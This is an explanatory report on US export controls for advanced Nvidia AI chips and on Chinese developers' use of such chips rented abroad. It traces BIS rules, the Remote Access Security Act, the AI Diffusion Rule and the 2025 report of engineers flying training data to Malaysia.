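# Reports of Chinese AI Training on US Chips Abroad, and the Choice Between Chip Location Checks and Remote-Access Rules

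## The chip controls and three routes to restricted chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models, and since mid-2025 news organisations, researchers and US officials have reported that some of these developers train on restricted Nvidia chips. In some reports, the developer rents computing time on chips in a third country, often in Southeast Asia. In others, smugglers bring the chips into China.

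The two practices call for different remedies. Location checks can detect exported chips that have been moved, but only access rules can address chips that stay where the exporter said they would be while customers in China use them over a network. The US government worked on both remedies between 2024 and December 2026, though it is less clear how much the reports influenced either.

### Licenses, and how BIS measures a chip

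The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need a license, for which destinations, users and uses. An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. License requirements also cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of user or use inside a foreign country. How restrictive a license requirement is depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. It may apply a presumption of approval, review them case by case, or apply a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban in practice.

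The controls matter because training a leading model takes many chips. A large model takes roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, performs at most 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real use. At that rate, one H100 would need about 800 years for the training run, while ten thousand would need about a month if they shared the work well. They would need fast links to do so, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory and the chips must exchange results at every step of training. A developer therefore needs a working data center, its own or someone else's.

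BIS expresses a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the legal definition of TPP as twice the peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps times the bit length. The rate is doubled because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chipmaker from changing the score by quoting a different precision. At 8 bits, for example, the H100 does about twice as many operations a second, so its TPP stays the same. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, scores far higher, at roughly 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300.

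Since late 2023, data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have fallen under the strictest control, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the same control if its performance per unit of area is high enough. BIS added this density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS calls the summed TPP of a group of chips aggregate TPP.

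### Which Nvidia chips may go to China

As of December 2026, Washington bars the export of Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin generation to China. It allows licensed sales of two older Hopper chips, the H200 and the weaker H20, to vetted Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, and BIS wrote the change into the regulations on 15 January 2026. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls within these limits, as does a competing AMD chip, the MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. No Blackwell data center chip comes close to qualifying. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers'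 orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

Two further conditions cover remote use. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that no forbidden party uses the chips over a network. The applicant must list remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent company is located, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. So BIS was already regulating remote access to some chips through license conditions in January 2026, ten months before it issued a general rule on the subject.

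BIS and its partner agencies approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee figure in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200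 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report carried by Republic World.

Beijing also restricted H200 imports, to favour domestic chips, and Reuters reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue, which would come to $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high.

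Because of the licensing history, a report of Nvidia chips in China doesn't always show a violation of export controls. A Blackwell chip in a mainland data center got there unlawfully, but an H200 there might have arrived under a license at any time after January 2026. A Chinese model trained on Blackwell chips may have used chips located outside China.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

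For most of the cloud industry's history, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that selling computing time is not an export. BIS (2009) took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion replying to a letter about "grid" and "cloud" computing. The EAR govern commodities, software and technology, and an exporter is someone who ships or transmits one of these. A cloud provider does neither, because the machine stays in its building while the customer sends in data and gets results back. If those results include controlled technology that then crosses a border, the customer is the exporter.

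BIS built on this twice, as the law firm Latham & Watkins recounts in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2011 it concluded that a provider needs no license for foreign staff who run its systems, even if customers store controlled data on those systems. In 2014 it again found no export when asked about software that customers use online without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). All three opinions depend on the particular facts of each case, and Latham & Watkins cautions that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. They also predate the chip controls by years, so the 2008 question about running programs on a distant machine was not asked with thousands of restricted GPUs in mind.

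After October 2022, a company in China could not buy the chips, but under the old position it could still use them remotely. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS license remote access to controlled items, believed that only Congress could close this gap. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" in such cases. BIS itself had argued for the bill, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

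The bill has not become law, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November 2026. Formally, the license still applies to the chip. A supplier needs one to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center will provide a large volume of computing (more than 12 million aggregate TPP) to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If the center takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs its own license. In effect, the rule regulates the service, and WilmerHale sees a lack of clarity about whether the existing statute lets BIS do that. BIS had asked Congress for the power, which gives the firm's doubt some support.

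BIS goes further in the same document. It now reads a 2023 control as already covering rentals in which a Chinese company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data center's computing power, with more than half of the total. It adds that companies that violated this requirement should report themselves. The National Law Review article openly mocks this as a prohibition that had supposedly been there all along without anyone seeing it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "contestable". The text gives BIS's reading some support, since the 2023 control speaks of chips "for" a Chinese entity, and chips in a data center that exists mainly to serve one Chinese client arguably fit that description. But few in the industry seem to have read it that way at the time.

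### Three routes

A Chinese developer that wants restricted Nvidia chips without an import license has three ways to get at their computing power.

The first route is offshore rental, which means paying for time on chips that are lawfully located outside China. The provider may be a large cloud company or a "neocloud", a firm whose main business is renting out AI chips. Until 19 November 2026, lawyers and companies generally regarded such rental as lawful, whatever the size of the order. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having been able to rent chips that they could not buy directly. Rental below the new volume threshold remains lawful without a license, as long as the Chinese customer is not the data center's main user. Rental of chips inside the United States also remains open because, as the National Law Review points out, the November 2026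 rule does not apply to chips that have not left the country.

A Chinese company might also try to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary, such as a unit in Singapore that orders servers for a data center there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this route in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Under this headquarters rule, a company counts as Chinese wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same goes for Macau, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo. A company covered by the rule needs a license for advanced chips, and BIS presumes denial. The H200 opening did not change this, so a Chinese company may now get a case-by-case review for H200s shipped to Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

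Many exporters were unsure for a year whether the headquarters rule still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved part of it into a much larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that regulation's new requirements, and some companies thought this pause was broader than it was. BIS stated in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the older headquarters requirement had never lapsed, including for recipients in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026). Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers cited in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction. The guidance did not change the rules on renting chips, and BIS assured "bona fide" data center operators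 that they could keep using the chips they had, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026).

The third route is diversion, which means moving a chip from its approved destination to a forbidden one. In smuggling, the deliberate form of diversion, a buyer in a permitted country orders servers, takes delivery, and sends them on to China. The onward shipment is illegal without a license, which a smuggler will not get. Even for the H200, the lenient review covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for reexports from third countries.

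Rental is probably the larger of the two practices in the news reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. These are forecasts, and smuggling is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. But the forecast share for rental is more than four times the share for smuggling, so rental could still be larger even if the smuggling figure is much too low.

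Rental can be hard to distinguish from purchase. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia, with no Chinese owner, buys chips with money borrowed against a long contract with a single Chinese developer. The neocloud is the legal buyer, but economically it is close to a purchasing agent for the developer. BIS's majority-user reading would cover this arrangement.

| Route | Legal position in December 2026 | Would a location check detect it? | Would an access rule forbid it? |
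|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore rental | Lawful in small volumes; large volumes need a license | No, because the chip has not moved | Yes, above the threshold and without a license |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | Needs a license, which BIS presumes it will deny | No, if the chip stays at the declared site | Largely redundant, since the headquarters rule already forbids the purchase |
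| Diversion into China | Unlawful without a license | Yes, if the check works and the chip is still subject to it | Adds little, since the move is already unlawful |

A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can show the difference between location checks and remote-access rules. A Malaysian company could buy a server and keep it at the site the exporter declared. A developer in Shenzhen, China, could then log in, upload data and code, train a model, and download the result. The fund manager Stephen Wu gave this example to the AFP news agency in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, saying the chip can sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Any location check would correctly place the chip in Johor, and making the check more accurate would not reveal the remote use.

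Wu also told AFP that US controls restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it. This is slightly overstated, because the headquarters rule has restricted who may buy chips since 2023. For rentals, it fairly described how the industry understood the law until the November 2026 rule.

An access rule, by contrast, can make the Shenzhen customer's contract unlawful but can't detect violations. To find one, BIS must learn who the customer is, which depends on what the data center knows and is willing to hand over. A customer who rents through a shell company whose address raises no suspicion may go undetected. And if someone ships the server from the Johor building to Shenzhen, the data center's customer records won't help find it, while a working location check would detect the move.

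### Four tests of influence

A report that comes out before a new control did not necessarily cause it. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence.

Dates are the easiest test to apply. A report cannot have inspired a proposal that predates it, though it may have sped the proposal up. The House of Representatives passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, and its sponsor reintroduced the bill in April 2025, according to Latham & Watkins. Both dates precede the wave of reports that began in mid-2025.

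It also matters whether lawmakers or officials cited the report when they acted. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, backed the bill by pointing to "American chips housed in data centers located outside of China". His wording shows that he had rental in mind, but not which account of it he had read, if any. A direct citation is better evidence of the report's influence, but it isn't conclusive, because politicians also cite recent news to support what they already wanted.

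A report about smuggled servers is a good argument for location checks but a poor one for an access rule, and the reverse is true of a report about rented servers. If a smuggling report precedes an access rule, any influence it had needs another explanation. Perhaps it turned opinion against chip sales in general, and lawmakers took up whichever measure was available. That does happen in Congress, but it is a weaker claim than saying the report was an argument for that measure.

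The last test is whether something other than the year-old report about rented chips in Malaysia could explain the November 2026 rule. The administration issued the rule just after the Republican Party's defeat in the midterm elections, which strengthened the advocates of tighter controls, according to the Bloomberg article in the Hindustan Times. The defeat is therefore another possible explanation.

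## 2022 to May 2025: a known gap for rented chips

In March 2023, less than six months after the October 2022 controls, the Financial Times reported that a Chinese company was renting chips it could no longer buy. The company was iFlytek, a state-backed voice recognition firm that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, and the chips were Nvidia A100s, the generation before Hopper. The story relied on two staffers. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* carries part of it.

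*Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, cautioned that a media report of this kind gave no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China. A Chinese cloud company could have bought A100s legally before October 2022 and rented them out in China. CSET thought renting chips abroad might become common if the chips available in China fell far behind those abroad.

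Later reports did place the chips outside China, at first often in the United States. Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole*, published by The Information in 2024, reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that state-owned China Telecom had sought a similar deal. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* reported that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about setting up their own data centers in the United States. According to Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*, two small American providers turned ByteDance and China Telecom away because the deals "seemed to go against the spirit of U.S. chip restrictions", though the providers evidently didn't think the deals were illegal.

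Chinese customers could also rent chips abroad. In *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, Osawa and Holmes reported that Google and Microsoft offered them Nvidia servers in data centers outside China, as did many smaller providers.

The best-documented early account is *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), which Reuters published in August 2024. It draws on public tender documents, which are firmer evidence than anonymous sources because the buyers wrote them, and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services in the previous year. Some of the sums were tiny. Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary for an Amazon account with access to A100 and H100 chips, according to Asia Financial. Even at a low price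 of $2 per chip-hour, that buys 14,000 hours on an H100, about one five-hundredth of what a 10^25-operation training run needs. Private companies like ByteDance don't publish tenders, so the documents contain little about the largest customers.

For rented chips, the growth of Malaysia's data centers was a more telling sign. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated on the ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of which were building directly while others rented from providers such as Oracle. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, three gigawatts could run about two million of them. That is an upper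 limit, since much of the capacity would have held other equipment, and Patel gave no figure for the Chinese share.

BIS's power to stop these rentals depended on whether exporting the chips required a license. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) argues that BIS had the authority to attach conditions to chip exports but historically did not use it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, however, say that licenses for the Middle East usually barred companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent from physical or virtual access to the chips. The accounts differ because license requirements varied by region. BIS had required a license for most of the Middle East since 2023, but a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia generally needed none, so BIS had no license there to attach conditions to. Export licensing also did not cover chips in American data centers, because a sale to a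 company operating in the United States is not an export.

### January 2024: a proposal to identify cloud customers

BIS published the first formal proposal on cloud customers on 29 January 2024, separately from the chip controls. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) was meant chiefly to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. It carried out two executive orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from October 2023 on AI.

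American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they used to log in. Corporate customers would also have had to disclose their beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

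The proposal would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department when they knew a foreign customer could be using their service to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department would have set the technical threshold for such a model, and could have based it on the amount of computing used in training.

ByteDance could have passed these checks under its own name and kept renting from Oracle. The government would have learned more about the arrangement, but it could have cut off an account only under "special measures", which required a finding about malicious cyber activity. BIS also proposed to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian neocloud that bought its own servers, unless it also resold an American company's service.

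Critics doubted that the proposed rule would achieve even its main purpose. In an earlier round of comments, some respondents had told the department that capable hackers would evade identity checks, and others had said that customers would move to foreign clouds. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal but predicted that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final, and President Trump revoked the October 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025.

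### September 2024: the House passes H.R. 8152

The House passed the first Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, by voice vote on 9 September 2024. Representative Mike Lawler of New York wrote the bill, which would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS license remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), as printed in the Congressional Record, defined remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, where that use "may pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Its examples of such uses included training an AI model that could make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to obtain, enable offensive cyber operations, or evade human control through deception. The list was illustrative, so BIS would have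 had to decide whether, say, a Chinese company's general-purpose chatbot posed a serious risk.

The definition applied "without regard to the physical location of the item", so it covered an H100 in Texas as well as one in Malaysia. In this respect the bill was broader than the November 2026 rule, which does not cover rentals inside the United States.

Lawler told the House that once the bill became law, "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited". The bill would only have given the government a power to regulate, which a later administration could have left unused. Gregory Meeks, who spoke for the Democrats, was more careful and said that remote access by Chinese companies "could" be a loophole. He added that the sponsors had changed the bill after its committee stage in response to the administration's comments.

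Neither man cited a news report. Lawler asserted that Chinese companies were already using controlled technology remotely, which fits the accounts of iFlytek and ByteDance but isn't specific to either. The Reuters article appeared 17 days before the vote, during the House's summer recess and after the bill had cleared committee. It did not prompt the bill, though it may have helped keep attention on the subject.

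The Senate received the bill on 10 September and sent it to the Banking Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8152* (2024). The bill expired in committee when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Lawler introduced a successor in April.

Tan suggests that the long failure to act may have had a strategic purpose. Rentals earn money for American companies, and US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. Washington can also use the threat of cutting off access as leverage, but would lose that leverage once it carried out the threat. These are reasonable arguments for restraint, but there is little sign that they explain the delay. Officials and lawmakers tried three times to regulate rentals between January 2024 and January 2025, and the one attempt that became a regulation went much further than the others.

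### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

The rule required a license for advanced chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement by country, creating what commentators described as three tiers. The first tier, made up of the United States and 18 partners including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could import chips almost freely. The third tier was China and other countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS continued to presume that licenses would be denied. All other countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

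Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million aggregate TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. An agreement with Washington could double that allocation. Chips sent to operators that BIS had approved in advance did not count against it. A company with "national" approval could install the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027. American and partner-country companies could get a "universal" approval to build in many countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any single country outside the first tier.

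Because the cap for everyone else was so low, large data centers in places like Malaysia would have needed BIS approval, which came with conditions on how operators used the chips and for whom. Under the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), applicants for national approval had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and update it twice a year. All approved operators had to account for the chips at each facility and disclose nearly all Chinese investment and lending.

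An approved operator needed permission from BIS to rent chips to any company headquartered outside the first tier for training a "controlled" model. A model was controlled if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times as many as the training run described earlier, and its developer kept the weights private. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS would raise the threshold if someone published the weights of a more capable model.

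The rule also controlled model weights. If a developer trained such a model abroad on controlled chips, the weights became subject to US export law, and sending them to China required a license that BIS would presumably deny. The same applied to weights trained in an American data center. A Chinese company could have trained a very large private model at Oracle but could not lawfully have sent the weights to China without a license. BIS told cloud providers to ask customers about such plans and warned that a provider that failed to ask could be aiding a violation.

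Opinions differed on whether this closed the rental gap. Harithas (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote that the framework went beyond hardware to close gaps in cloud access. Lennart Heim of the RAND think tank said on ChinaTalk that the rule "doesn't cover" remote use from China.

For most rentals, Heim's account was closer to the text. A Chinese customer could still have rented chips to train a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about ten months to reach that threshold, so even very large projects could be exempt. Renting chips for inference (running a finished model) also remained lawful. BIS said it would forbid this abroad only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States, presumably because customers would otherwise have moved to American clouds.

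The rules were even looser for small operators. A buyer outside China with no Chinese parent could import up to 26.9 million aggregate TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license. To use this exception, the buyer had to sign a certificate, but the certificate did not specifically limit renting the chips to Chinese customers. With 1,700 H100s, a customer could have trained a model using 10^25 operations in about six months.

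The rule also contained an early form of location check, four months before senators and representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, and BIS suggested using "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping measures how long a signal takes to reach a machine and come back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a short time proves that the machine is close. According to Jimmy Goodrich, another guest on ChinaTalk, BIS had already asked companies about controls built into chips in October 2023 and received a lukewarm response.

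### May 2025: the withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to a second tier. The department did not argue that Chinese rentals were harmless. It promised a replacement but did not describe one. The lawyers on Mondaq inferred from press reports that the administration preferred to negotiate country by country, as it was doing in the Gulf.

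The complaint about second-tier status was partly justified, because the training condition applied to Indian and Brazilian customers just as it did to Chinese ones, although the worry was mainly about China. A narrower rule could have covered only companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, as the older headquarters rule already did for purchases.

BIS did address that narrower subject the same day. Its press release announced a warning about using American chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models", but the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) covered only some training and no inference.

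The statement updated BIS's earlier advisory opinions and named three activities that might need a license. The first was supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for companies headquartered in China. The second was switching a provider's existing chips to such training, which BIS treated as an in-country transfer. The third was any support that an American person or company gave to such training.

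For all three, a license was required only if there was "knowledge" that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence user or purpose. In export law, military intelligence means the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces, a much smaller group than the military as a whole. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and a company may not protect itself by avoiding the facts.

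### What remained lawful

The May 2025 statement did not prohibit ordinary commercial training. According to the Mondaq lawyers' reading, training a model for a Chinese company was a red flag that obliged the supplier to investigate further, but not a violation in itself. If the investigation found no weapons or military-intelligence purpose, the deal could go ahead. In companion guidance, BIS asked exporters to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. By the same estimate of power use, a 10-megawatt data center could power about 7,000 H100s.

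| What a Chinese company does with rented chips | Under the Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Under the May 2025 policy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a private model above 10^26 operations at an approved operator in Malaysia | Needs BIS permission | Lawful without known weapons or military-intelligence use |
| Trains a smaller model there | Lawful, though the operator may have to report the customer | Lawful on the same condition |
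| Runs a finished model there | Lawful | Not addressed |
| Trains a private model above 10^26 operations in the United States | Lawful, but sending the weights to China needs a license | Lawful on the same condition |

General-purpose models made the knowledge test hard to apply. A language model that answers customers' questions can also summarise intercepted messages. Its developer may not know during training who will use it, and the cloud provider usually knows less. Tan notes that providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, though they technically could. A provider could ask the required questions, get an innocent answer and proceed, unless the customer had visible ties to weapons programmes or military intelligence.

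BIS could still add foreign companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist, for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Almost any capable model could arguably fit that description. A neocloud that depends on buying Nvidia chips had reason to fear being listed, but the threat depended on BIS's willingness to use it, and companies had no clear standard for avoiding it.

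The May 2025 statement also bears on BIS's position in November 2026 that a 2023 control had always covered data centers whose majority user is Chinese. In the statement, BIS warned companies about training for Chinese customers under the part of the regulations that contains that control, but didn't mention a majority-user test. The control's text, as restated in the Diffusion Rule, gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, not a foreign provider with a Chinese customer.

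## June to December 2025: reports of training in Southeast Asia

A month after the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, the Wall Street Journal published a detailed account of a Chinese company training a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. By the end of 2025, reporters had described similar arrangements for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and a Shanghai startup called INF Tech. Tencent reportedly used chips in Japan and Australia, and the other three used chips in Southeast Asia. All of these accounts describe rental, although in one retelling the chips were taken to China, which would have been legally very different.

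### Four suitcases of hard drives

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers planned to load their data, train a model there and take it home. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal on 12 June, in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, without naming the company, the data center or the type of chip.

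A server of this kind usually holds eight GPUs, so the company probably had access to about 2,400. If they were H100s, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about four months. The engineers were back in China within about three months, so they could have trained a fairly large model, though not one of the largest.

People involved told Huang and Lin that each trip took months to plan. The team had spent more than eight weeks in China optimising the data sets and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country.

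The developer had used the same data center since July 2024, at first through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, and late in 2024 the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

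The new Malaysian company made no difference under the headquarters rule, because that rule depends on the ultimate parent, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) confirms. As the industry then understood the rule, it did not cover the arrangement because someone else owned the servers. The company mainly helped the customer get past audits, since a vendor checking the customer's name would find local directors and an offshore parent.

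Whether this was remote access is also debatable. The bill that the House passed in 2024 defined remote access as using a chip over a network from somewhere other than the chip's location. Engineers who carry their data into the building and run the training there arguably fall outside that definition, though colleagues in Beijing may well have logged in too. The November 2026 rule avoids the problem because it depends on which companies get the computing power, regardless of where their engineers are.

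Huang and Lin had a corporate registry document that lists the Kuala Lumpur company's directors and parent but contains nothing about hard drives or training. Their account of the flights, the servers and the reasons for changing subsidiaries comes from people they did not name. The account is specific and those people had taken part in the work, which makes it more credible, but an outsider can't check it without knowing which company it was.

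The reporters also quoted Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, who had put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center. Ooi recalled hearing that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up". Unnamed sources described another case, in which a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company.

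The article's trade figures are harder to interpret. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Some of those chips may have served Chinese customers in Malaysia and some Western ones, and smugglers may have sent others on to China. The real-estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle put the combined data center capacity of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2 gigawatts, well below the 3 gigawatts that Dylan Patel had estimated in January for Malaysia alone. Patel may have counted sites still under construction, or Jones Lang LaSalle may have left out data centers that companies built for their own use.

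Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the Journal that remote use by Chinese companies was "something we were consistently concerned about". Nvidia defended foreign data centers in general, arguing that American security benefits when the world's cloud services run on American equipment. The Commerce Department did not respond.

### How much data the engineers carried

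Many readers met this story with a much larger number in it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* put the data at 4.8 petabytes, having taken 80 terabytes as the capacity of each drive:

4 engineers × 15 drives × 80 terabytes = 4,800 terabytes, or 4.8 petabytes

Huang and Lin wrote that the engineers each carried 15 drives and that "the drives contained 80 terabytes" of spreadsheets, images and video clips. This most naturally means 80 terabytes in all, but it could also mean 80 terabytes per suitcase.

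| Meaning of "80 terabytes" | Average per drive | Total | Transfer at 100 megabits a second | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 drives together | 1.3 TB | 80 TB | 74 days | 7 days |
| Each suitcase | 5.3 TB | 320 TB | 10 months | 30 days |
| Each drive | 80 TB | 4,800 TB | 12 years | 15 months |

The size of the drives rules out the largest figure. In early 2025 the biggest hard drives held less than 40 terabytes. A few solid-state drives for data centers held more than 80, but they cost many thousands of dollars each and people don't ordinarily call them hard drives. An average of 1.3 terabytes would be normal for portable drives. The per-suitcase reading is physically possible but fits the wording less well, so the best reading is 80 terabytes in total.

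That is still a lot of data. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which would take up around 60 terabytes at four characters per token. Video needs far more space than text for the same number of examples, so one can't infer the model's size from the amount of data in the suitcase.

The engineers flew the data abroad because they judged it the fastest way to move it. Huang and Lin reported that sending it over the internet could have taken months, which for 80 terabytes implies a connection of around 100 megabits a second. Data centers can have much faster lines, but a company in China may get far less than the nominal speed on an ordinary connection abroad. A dedicated line at one gigabit a second would have taken about a week. The estimate of months is therefore believable for this company's connection,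 but it doesn't show that every company would have to fly its data out to train abroad.

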